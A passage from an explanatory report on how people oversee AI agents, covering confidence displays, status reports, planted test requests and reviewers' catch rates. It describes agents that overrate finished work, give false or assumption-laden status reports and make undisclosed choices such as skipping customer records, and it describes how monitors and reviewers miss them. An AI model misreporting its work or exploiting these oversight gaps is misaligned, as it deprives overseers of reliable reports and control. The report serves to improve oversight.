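where γ sets the strength of the distortion. With the value of 0.71 that the researchers took from a survey of Americans, a stated 5 percent feels like 11 percent and a stated 90 percent feels like 79. To make a chance feel like 80 percent, the system would have to display about 91.

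When the researchers adjusted the calibrated probabilities in this way, people's actions followed them significantly more closely in both experiments. That doesn't show that people made better decisions. The adjustment also spreads the numbers out, which makes high ones easier to tell from low ones and could by itself strengthen the correlation between the numbers and people's actions. The adjustment is risky for an approval gate. A manager who approves only plans with at least an 85 percent chance of success, for example, would wrongly approve one with an 80 percent chance if it were displayed as 91 percent.

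Nizri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. Overstatement can help when people would otherwise ignore good advice, but it is very unlikely to help them review an agent that fails most of the time.

### The explanation around the number

The manager also reads the agent's description of its plan, which may affect her more than the estimate does. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each of 301 people a language model's answers to 40 questions. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's internal probability for it.

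With the model's ordinary explanations, participants' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, only a little better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of question, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants were more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure", and in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The extra length did not help them recognize errors. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence. If an agent adds three paragraphs of reasoning to its plan, the manager may well feel surer of the plan without being any better at spotting its errors.

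Participants' estimates improved in calibration and discrimination when the wording matched the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the judgments in which the two happened to match, and did not test it on new participants. The method also requires the model's probability to be informative, and the coding agents' estimates of their own success were poor predictors of which attempts would fail.

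Explanations can be more useful than probabilities when people can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the American law school admission test. In each condition, 20 people answered ten questions with an AI that was right about six of them. The table shows how often participants found the correct answer when the AI was wrong.

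| What participants saw | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer with probabilities | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| AI's answer with its explanation | 16.2% | 47.5% |

The difference on the puzzles could be due to chance, and the probabilities and explanations there came from different AI systems. The result for logic questions is firmer. Participants who saw explanations answered 72.5 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 47.0 percent for those who saw probabilities and 48.5 percent for those who saw only the AI's answer. One likely reason is that a reader can check a written argument against the question, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to verify. The manager can likewise check record counts and a list of mismatches, so these probably deserve more space in the approval box than the estimate.

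### What experts relied on when they delegated

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of each match, an agent could answer questions on its own unless its team muted it. The team had to decide whether to mute the agent before knowing its answer, much as a reviewer approves a plan before seeing the result. In the other part, the players gave their own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

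The agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of the 387 decisions about muting it. These decisions mostly helped, as eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their agents on. But 73 percent of the decisions to mute came later than ideal, often after the agent had made serious mistakes.

Confidence scores had much less influence on the 1,440 decisions about final answers. An observer who watched the recordings attributed only 2.2 percent of the revised answers to the scores, and those answers were right 52.3 percent of the time. Scores from different agents were not comparable. In one case, an agent wrongly answered "carbon" with a score of 93 percent, while another correctly answered "nitrogen" with a score of 87 percent. A company would create the same problem if it showed its manager uncorrected estimates from two different agents.

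The players' own opinions influenced them more. When their first answer was wrong and one agent agreed with it, they failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. A manager who already expects the migration to work may treat a high estimate as confirmation and approve it without checking further.

Gor and colleagues only observed these choices. Confident agents may also have written better explanations or had easier questions, so the study can't show how players would have reacted to different scores. The scores were also quite unreliable, so players who ignored them may have been sensible to do so.

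### When experience corrects misplaced trust

People can learn to correct a biased number without help under good conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) told 200 people that an AI was judging which color had the most dots in a short animation. The colors were actually equally common, so participants could tell whether the AI was "right" only by learning what its confidence scores meant. They made 50 judgments and learned the answer immediately after each one. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the groups differed in how its confidence scores related to its accuracy.

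| Confidence scores | Judgments correct, trials 1–10 | Judgments correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

The group with inflated scores accepted 62 percent of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19 percent at the end. Reversed scores, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, were much harder to learn. In the last 20 trials, 44 percent of the participants who saw reversed scores were still right no more than 60 percent of the time, compared with fewer than 15 percent in each of the other groups.

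Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation for how people translate a displayed probability into a perceived one. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), which is zero at 50 percent and rises with the probability:

perceived log-odds = *b* + *w* × displayed log-odds

Here *b* is a person's basic trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to changes in its scores. At the estimated average values, people at first treated a displayed 60 percent as about 70 percent. By the end, people shown inflated scores treated it as about one in three.

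After each trial, *b* changes by a learning rate multiplied by the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the perceived probability. Suppose someone in the group with inflated scores thinks the AI has an 80 percent chance of being right. If the AI is wrong, *b* falls by 0.46 × 0.8, or about 0.37. If it is right, *b* rises by 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.06. One failure therefore lowers basic trust about as much as six successes raise it.

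The experiment gave people unusually good conditions for learning. An ideal observer could have used the scores to judge the AI correctly 97 percent of the time, a much stronger signal than any of the coding agents' estimates provided. Participants also saw 50 similar cases in a few minutes, about half of them failures. The manager's experience will usually teach her less, for several reasons:

- **Failures may be rare.** If 2 percent of plans fail, she has a 36 percent chance of seeing no failure in 50 approvals. She then can't tell whether a displayed 99.9 percent should have been 98.
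- **Outcomes may come late.** The accountant may notice the missing phone numbers two months after the migration, when nobody remembers what the estimate was.
- **Causes may be unclear.** If orders stop arriving, the fault may lie with the agent, the hosting company or an unrelated change to the website.
- **Rejected plans produce no outcome.** In daily use, unlike in a test, nobody runs them.
- **The developer may change the model.** What she learned about the old agent's estimates may not apply to the new one's. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an update could lead people to trust an AI at the wrong times even though it had become more accurate.

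*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much feedback matters. Participants discussed five science and reasoning questions with an assistant that displayed no probabilities and was instructed to argue for the right answer, the wrong one or a mixture. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted a consistently helpful assistant's answer 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong assistant's answer 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and the two assistants were about equally persuasive.

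Feedback did not always give enough protection. The first experiment, with 123 participants, ended with a question that the participant had been unsure about. Even after being wrong in all four previous conversations, the assistant persuaded 61 percent of participants to change their answer. In a survey afterward, participants rated it as often wrong. Many of them had therefore accepted its advice despite noticing its poor record.

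### The missing experiment

Most of these experiments concern advice on single questions, where a person picks an answer and no action follows. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies both whether an agent must wait for approval and which feasibility estimate the reviewer sees. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for research on whether people trust agents more appropriately when they see measured reliability instead of the agent's own statement, and whether they understand numbers better than categories such as "high" and "low".

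A direct test could have half of the reviewers approve or reject each plan before the agent acts, while the other half watch the agent and can interrupt it. Within each half, some reviewers would see no estimate, some the agent's original estimate and some a corrected one. All of them would review the same plans, including some the researchers knew would fail. The gains and losses should vary so that the same estimate is sometimes above the threshold and sometimes below it.

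The estimate might affect reviewers at an approval gate differently from people watching the work. Reviewers at a gate must answer, and a high number gives them a quick reason to say yes. Someone watching the work can wait to see how it goes, so the same number might influence them less. If reviewers at the gate caught fewer bad plans with the original estimate than with none, developers should remove it from the approval box.

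### What to display

Until somebody runs that test, the choice has to depend on how good the estimates are. A single number is reasonable if the estimates have shown good calibration and discrimination on similar tasks. The approval box could show the break-even probability beside it, so that a manager who sees 77 percent also sees that approval requires 67 percent. Somebody other than the agent should supply the gain and loss used to calculate that threshold.

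Past frequencies are often a better choice. If the manager reads that "16 of the last 20 migrations like this one worked", she can see where the number comes from and question it. She may know that the earlier databases were much smaller, or that the company has since switched to a different model. Zhang and colleagues used a similar format because earlier research suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities, but their study did not compare the two.

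A range shows how much evidence there is. The 95 percent interval runs from about 58 to 92 percent after 16 successes in 20 attempts, and from about 74 to 85 percent after 160 in 200. The best estimate is 80 percent in both cases, so the range makes no difference to the average gain from one decision about merging records. It matters more when the manager is deciding whether to give the agent standing permission, because only 20 attempts leave a real possibility that the success rate is below 67 percent. She could wait for more results before granting it. None of the experiments described here tested ranges, so it is unclear whether reviewers would use them this way.

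Understating a plan's chance of success may be a useful way to train reviewers, but during a real approval it could make them reject plans that would have worked. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 people practiced judging whether images of blood cells showed signs of cancer, with help from an AI that was 94 percent accurate. Only those who saw understated probabilities later became better calibrated when they worked without the AI. They did so mainly by making less extreme judgments, and their ability to tell the cells apart improved no more than other participants'.

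If the estimates barely distinguish plans that will succeed from plans that will fail, it is probably best not to show them for individual plans. The manager could see the agent's overall success rate once, when she starts using the agent. Leaving out the individual estimates would make more room in the approval box for evidence she can check.

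## Checking the system's reports of what it has done

A status report such as "Migration complete: 4,000 records copied, all checks passed" makes it easy for the manager to approve deleting the old database. She has some reason to be cautious, since agents tend to overrate finished work, as Kaddour and colleagues found with code.

### How a status report can mislead

A reassuring report can hide at least four different problems.

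| Problem | The agent's report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The step did not happen | "Compared the copy with the original" | The comparison stopped with an error before it read any records |
| The step happened differently | "Copied the records to the new database" | The records went into a test database with a similar name |
| The report rests on an unstated assumption | "Copied all current customers" | The agent assumed that anyone without an order in two years had left, and skipped 130 people |
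| The test could not have revealed the fault | "Record counts match" | All 4,000 records arrived, but without their phone numbers |

The first two reports are false, but the other two can be accurate, so an agent that never made a false statement could still lead the manager to delete records she needs.

A log of the agent's commands helps with the first problem only if it includes their results. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule that a command without a confirmed result proves only that the agent attempted it. The paper also distinguishes planning a step from carrying it out, and claiming to have verified something from having verified it.

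In one of their test cases, adapted from a documented problem, an agent had to check that its software could reach an outside service. The checks passed because the software reused a stored response. It never sent a live request, so the checks didn't show whether it could reach the service.

### What people miss in a long record

Many agents show a record of their steps so that users can check the work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). All participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier, which lists the agent's plan, actions and summaries beside screenshots of its browser.

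In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors. One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and one because they happened to be watching at the time.

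The study measured how often people and agent failed together, so it doesn't show what share of the agent's errors people caught. More useful is its description of how people checked. Several looked mainly at the final answer and opened the record only if something seemed wrong. This is much like the cycle Zhou and colleagues observed, and it works badly when a wrong answer looks ordinary. For example, the manager would have no reason to look for missing phone numbers after seeing a total of 4,000 records.

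Participants also found the record long and repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it.

### Do better summaries help?

The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second was a written explanation that linked its claims to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct or replied that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

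| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Written explanation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this kind of judgment. For the migration, it would show "copy, compare, connect", which is a sensible order whether or not the phone numbers were copied.

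The difference between 39 and 65 percent is weak evidence. Each figure comes from 23 judgments, and the 95 percent intervals run from about 22 to 59 percent and from about 45 to 81 percent. The summaries were also tested on different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. Eight of the 12 people had also taken part in the first study.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and users could click through to the evidence in the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

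Accuracy was 77 percent with the new interface and 73 percent with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages also make it possible to work out where those two judgments came from:

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch an error | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
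| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The catch rate was therefore the same, 54 percent, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false rejections. With the new interface, people found errors faster but became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their confidence was higher for those answers (4.82) than for the errors they caught (4.23).

Twelve people are too few to establish either effect. The 95 percent interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday use.

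Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the false confidence. They wrote the summaries by hand but followed the agent's own record, so any requirement wrongly recorded as met got a check mark. Such a list makes a false report more convincing. If the manager's approval box shows a check mark beside "records compared", she needs to know whether the agent or a separate program put it there.

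### Why running tests did not amount to checking

Programmers have better ways to check an agent's work than most reviewers, because they can run the code and see what it does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python checked a coding agent's work. Each participant did six short tasks with the agent. Its code was right in two tasks, failed visibly in two and had a hidden defect in two. The software ran automatic checks before participants could hand in their work, and the code with hidden defects passed them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

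| Task | Hidden defect | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |
| Build attendance lists | Left members out of the second class they attended | 3 of 12 |
| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 |
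| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Total the charges for each member | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. Six people fixed both of theirs, 16 fixed one and 14 fixed none.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases, this checking was too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. In 40 cases, participants examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways.

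In the task with charges and refunds, a participant could test the code without exposing the fault. For an approved charge of $50 and a canceled charge of $20, the defective code gives the right total, $50. A test with a charge of $50 and a refund of $50 could expose the fault, because the total should be zero but the code still gives $50.

A short calculation shows how much a passed test is worth. If *b* is the chance that the work is faulty before the test, *m* the chance that faulty work passes and *s* the chance that sound work passes, the chance of a fault after a pass is

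*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*s*)

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the copied records are faulty. If faulty and sound copies are equally likely to pass the agent's tests, the chance is still 10 percent after a copy passes. If sound copies always pass and only one faulty copy in ten does, the chance falls to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1 percent. She can't tell which case applies from the number of tests passed. A count of records, for example, can be right even when the phone numbers are wrong, so it would not reduce her fear about them.

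Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had missed a defect. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so requiring people to spend longer on each task might not produce the same benefit.

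Feedback seems to have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They checked about as often as before but chose more relevant tests and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after such a failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it could easily be due to chance.

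The range from 8 to 75 percent in the table suggests that the overall rate of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants also had little at stake, and one said the tasks had not seemed to deserve much effort. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, but experience with agents made no measurable difference.

### Watching the agent work

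The manager could avoid relying on the final report by watching the agent carry out the migration. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of supervision on websites with deceptive designs, such as pre-ticked boxes or charges hidden in small print. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others by watching recorded videos of Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser. One panel showed the agent's plan in words and another showed its actions on the screen. Participants could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval or skip ahead to signal disagreement.

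Eight participants described switching back and forth between the panels, and they often missed the agent's actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants' attention also narrowed to whatever the agent was doing, and one said of the products on a page, "I did not even see other ones". When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants answered no 66 percent of the time while supervising the agent and 59 percent while working alone.

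Even so, supervision usually led to better results. Tang and colleagues write that people avoided the deceptive design more often in 14 of 16 tasks, but the rates they list show an improvement in 10, no difference in four and a decline in two. For pre-ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33 to 80 percent. Some of the improvement may be due to Operator, which the researchers had picked because it was the most cautious agent in an earlier test. Participants also tended to stop a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which protected them from tricks they had not noticed.

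That habit helps catch actions that look odd, but it helps less with omissions. If the manager watches 4,000 records scroll by, she sees what the agent copies, but nothing draws her attention to the 130 customers it skipped.

### Using a model to find undisclosed choices

Another model could read the whole record and point out decisions that the agent never mentioned. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark to test this on software projects, with 100 examples in each of three parts:

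- In one part, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's description, and the model had to find behavior in the code that the description no longer covered.
- In another, they made five changes to each project that contradicted its description but still passed its existing tests. The model had to find the changes.
- The last part used real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The model saw only the record before the objection and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention.

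The last part is closest to the manager's problem. In one example, an agent cleans up after a session in a way that could delete data the user wanted to keep. Eight recent models took the test, and two other models scored how well each answer matched the decision in question. None of the eight scored above 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sun and colleagues also tried giving the models a more organized record. A fixed program grouped each request with the actions that followed and the agent's subsequent report, and kept links to the original evidence. This made the three easier to compare and improved most scores, though usually not by much.

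The researchers also measured false alarms, using 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert in 90 percent of the first group and 88 percent of the second, so its alerts gave almost no indication of whether a session contained such a decision. GLM-5.3 did better with the organized record, raising alerts in 54 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second. But if only one session in 20 contained such a decision, about 85 percent of its alerts would still be false.

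The benchmark tested models working alone, so it doesn't show whether their alerts would help people make better decisions. Sun and colleagues also connected the organized record to Codex in five research tasks. Codex disclosed the main problem when the review was added, but not without it, though they ran each version only once. For now, an alert gives the manager a reason to investigate, but the absence of alerts is poor evidence that the agent made no unannounced choices.

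### A check before the next approval

These studies suggest a procedure to follow just before giving approval. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure, but each part addresses a failure seen in the studies.

1. State what the last step was supposed to change. "The new database should contain every customer, with all their details" is specific enough to check, while "the migration should have worked" is not.
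2. Name an observation that would show that the step had failed. If the result would look the same either way, choose another.
3. Write down the result a successful step should give. In five cases in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants had the revealing result in front of them and did not recognize it. An expected answer of "zero" makes a total of $50 harder to overlook.
4. Get the observation from a source other than the agent's summary.
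5. If the result differs from the expected one, or nobody can obtain it, treat the step as unfinished and don't approve the next one.

Here is how the manager might apply this to the migration:

| Before she approves | Observation that would show a failure | Where she gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the website and billing (step five) | The new database has fewer customers than the old one, or more customers without a phone number | A fixed query that somebody other than the agent wrote, run on both databases |
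| Deleting the old copy (step six) | A new order is missing from the new database | An order she places on the website herself and then looks up |
| Deleting the old copy (step six) | Something still depends on the old database | A week with the old database switched off but not deleted |

The query in the first row is better than checking a few records. If 130 of the 4,000 customers have lost their phone numbers, a random sample of 20 has only about a 48 percent chance of including at least one of them. Comparing the number of blank phone fields in the two databases reveals the loss. The query must also cover the details that matter, so the manager should ask the people who use the records which ones they would miss first.

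Asking the same agent whether it is sure does not provide a separate source of evidence. The raw output of its commands is better evidence than its description of them, because the software records what they returned. But the agent still chose the commands, so the output could be a correct count from the wrong database. The manager should therefore choose the database and the query herself, or have a colleague do it.

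Checking for unstated assumptions takes one more step, because the manager can't test for a choice she doesn't know about. She can ask the agent to list every record it skipped, merged or changed, then check that the records copied and the records left out add up to the original 4,000, a total that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent reports 3,870 copied and none left out, she knows that 130 customers are unaccounted for.

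All this would be excessive for a step the agent can repeat in a minute. For the deletion, switching off the old database for a week first may be the most valuable check, because it can reveal a dependency that nobody thought to list. If the accountant's spreadsheets stop working that week, the manager can switch the database back on.

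## Measuring how many bad actions reviewers stop

A careful checking procedure protects the customer records only if the manager still follows it when a dangerous request arrives. Her approval rate can't show whether she does. If five of 1,000 requests are dangerous, her approval rate is 99.5 percent whether she rejects those five or five harmless ones that she misread.

A record of accidents can't show what share of bad actions a reviewer stops, because it includes only the ones that got through and that somebody noticed. To measure that share, somebody has to know beforehand which requests are bad.

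### Planting test requests

The company can arrange this by slipping its own requests in among the agent's:

1. Write the test requests in pairs, one dangerous and one that looks much like it but is harmless.
2. Make sure that approving a test request does nothing. The approval box shows the invented command, but the software never runs it.
3. Choose at random, before a session starts, when each test request will appear.
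4. Record each decision and tell the reviewer afterward which requests were tests.
5. Count the share of dangerous requests that she stopped and the share of harmless ones that she stopped.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study that used language models as simulated reviewers, reports both shares, one for attacks and one for harmless "near misses". For the migration, the pairs might look like this:

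| Dangerous request | Harmless near miss |
|---|---|
| Delete the customer table in the live database | Delete the customer table in the test copy |
| Send the customer list to an unknown address | Send the customer list to the company's own backup server |
| Give the agent full control of the billing system | Let the agent read one billing report |

Without the near misses in the second column, a manager who refuses every request containing the word "delete" would look excellent on the first row. She rejects the near misses too, which shows that she isn't reading the database's name. Near misses are harder to judge than ordinary requests, so she will probably wrongly reject a larger share of them than of the harmless requests in her normal work. To estimate what false rejections cost the company, someone also has to check how many of the real requests she rejected were fine.

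Measuring one reviewer's catch rate precisely takes a long time. If she stops three of 20 dangerous test requests, the 95 percent interval for her catch rate runs from about 5 to 36 percent. If she stops 30 of 50, it runs from about 46 to 72 percent. Planting test requests more often would narrow the interval sooner, but it would also change her behavior, because a reviewer who knows that every tenth request is a test will read more carefully than one who expects a test once a month. The test requests should also fit the work she is reviewing. During a customer migration, an order to erase the payroll is easier to spot than a deletion that names the wrong one of two databases.

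### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic used planted requests in an experiment published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

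The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
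| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many cases, chance explains very little of the difference. The 95 percent intervals run from about 12 to 16 percent for the testers and from about 87 to 91 percent for the automated reviewer.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They stopped 15 percent of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943, six more than the automated reviewer alone. Perhaps the harmful commands that the model missed were also hard for people to recognize.

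The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

### How far the result applies

As with its usage figures, Anthropic had a commercial reason to make manual approval look bad, and it did not publish the planted commands or say how it chose them. The automated reviewer is built to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If the planted commands came from those categories, the test was unusually well suited to the automated reviewer.

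The testers also had little to protect, since they were not working in their own code. A tester who noticed a command that would erase everything might reasonably have thought that nothing in a test environment was worth saving. A developer whose own project is at risk has a stronger reason to refuse and knows better which files matter. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

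Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice would make little sense if reviewers always missed 86 percent of dangerous commands. The experiment measured only how often reviewers catch an unexpected deletion among dozens of routine requests, which is a different task from checking a single database deletion.

Another experiment produced a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what it should have done. People who had to decide on each action approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions and stopped the rest, about 60 percent. But more than a third of the actions were bad, and the day was short. The instructions and the kinds of bad action also differed,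 so the comparison can't show which difference raised the catch rate.

People also did better than Anthropic's testers when checking was their main task. Participants caught 54 percent of an agent's wrong answers in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and fixed 39 percent of the hidden defects in the one by Dissanayake and colleagues. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore best taken as a sign of how little people may catch when approvals are routine and they have little at stake. A company would need to test its own reviewers to know their catch rate.

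### What a catch rate leaves out

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers stopped safe commands. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the testers failed to recognize danger or were very reluctant to say no.

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities as sensitivity (d′) and response bias, and both calculations need the false-rejection rate. A common measure of a reviewer's bias is

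*c* = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

where z is the same conversion as in the formula for d′. A value of zero means that she leans neither way, and a high positive value means that she approves unless the evidence is very strong. Three invented false-rejection rates show how much depends on the missing number:

| If the testers stopped this share of safe commands | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (*c*) |
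|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 |

In the first row, the testers are equally likely to stop a safe command and a dangerous one, so their decisions contain no information about which commands are dangerous. In the last row, they are almost as good at telling the two apart as the manager in the earlier example who caught 80 percent of bad requests, but they need much stronger evidence of danger before they refuse.

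Reviewers who can't recognize a dangerous command need a clearer request or better evidence. Those who can recognize it but hesitate to reject it may need permission to delay the work, or a button for asking the agent to explain the command instead of rejecting it.

The same gap affects the automated reviewer's score. With a catch rate of 89 percent, its sensitivity would be about 3.6 if it blocked 1 percent of safe commands, but about 1.8 if it blocked 30 percent. At 30 percent, it would be slightly worse at telling safe commands from dangerous ones than the testers in the last row, even though it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands.

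### Why reviewers may stop fewer bad requests over time

Fatigue may explain only part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late cases come from different people. Someone who approves everything without reading it gets through more requests in an hour, and so is more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random, or how many cases fell into each group. The automated reviewer's steady rate suggests that the late commands were not generally harder to recognize.

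Even a real decline could mean that the testers became worse at telling bad commands from safe ones, or only that they became more willing to approve. Their sensitivity, which measures how well they told the two apart, would have stayed the same if they wrongly stopped 3 percent of safe commands early on and 0.5 percent later. If they wrongly stopped 3 percent throughout, it would have dropped from about 0.9 to 0.2.

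#### Habituation

People respond less to something they have seen many times without consequence. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to repeated security warnings over time. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* was concerned about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones. The developer said, "after that, I stopped caring."

Reviews of finished code show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates for code written by the agent Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers as they gained experience with it. For Devin, another coding agent, the rate rose by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers. Among the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, it rose for 65 percent.

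The agents may have written better code, or the reviewers may have learned that the code deserved more trust. The study favors habituation because of how reviewers' commenting effort changed, but good code also leaves less to comment on. Planting defects in the code would distinguish these explanations, because reviewers with well-founded trust should still catch them.

#### Rare dangers

A reviewer may stop fewer bad requests when they are rare even if she stays equally alert. Signal detection theory gives the cutoff that minimizes the average cost of mistakes. She should reject a request when what she sees is at least β times as likely to come from a bad request as from a good one, where

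β = [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × (*R* / *L*)

As before, *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *R* is the cost of a needless rejection and *L* is the loss from a bad action that gets through. In this example, *R* is $20, *L* is $1,000 and the manager's sensitivity is 2.

If 5 percent of requests are bad, β is 0.38, and at the best cutoff the reviewer stops 93 percent of the bad requests and 30 percent of the good ones. If only 0.5 percent are bad, β rises to 3.98, and she should stop 62 percent of the bad requests and 5 percent of the good ones. Her effort and her ability to tell bad requests from good ones are the same in both cases, but she needs stronger evidence to justify a refusal when bad requests are rarer.

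Missing a catastrophic action is still unacceptable. At the best cutoff for a loss of $100,000, she would stop more than 99 percent of the bad requests even at the lower base rate, but she would also reject 73 percent of the good ones, which nobody could keep up for long. For such actions, she needs evidence that raises her sensitivity, such as the fixed query on both databases.

#### Little return on attention

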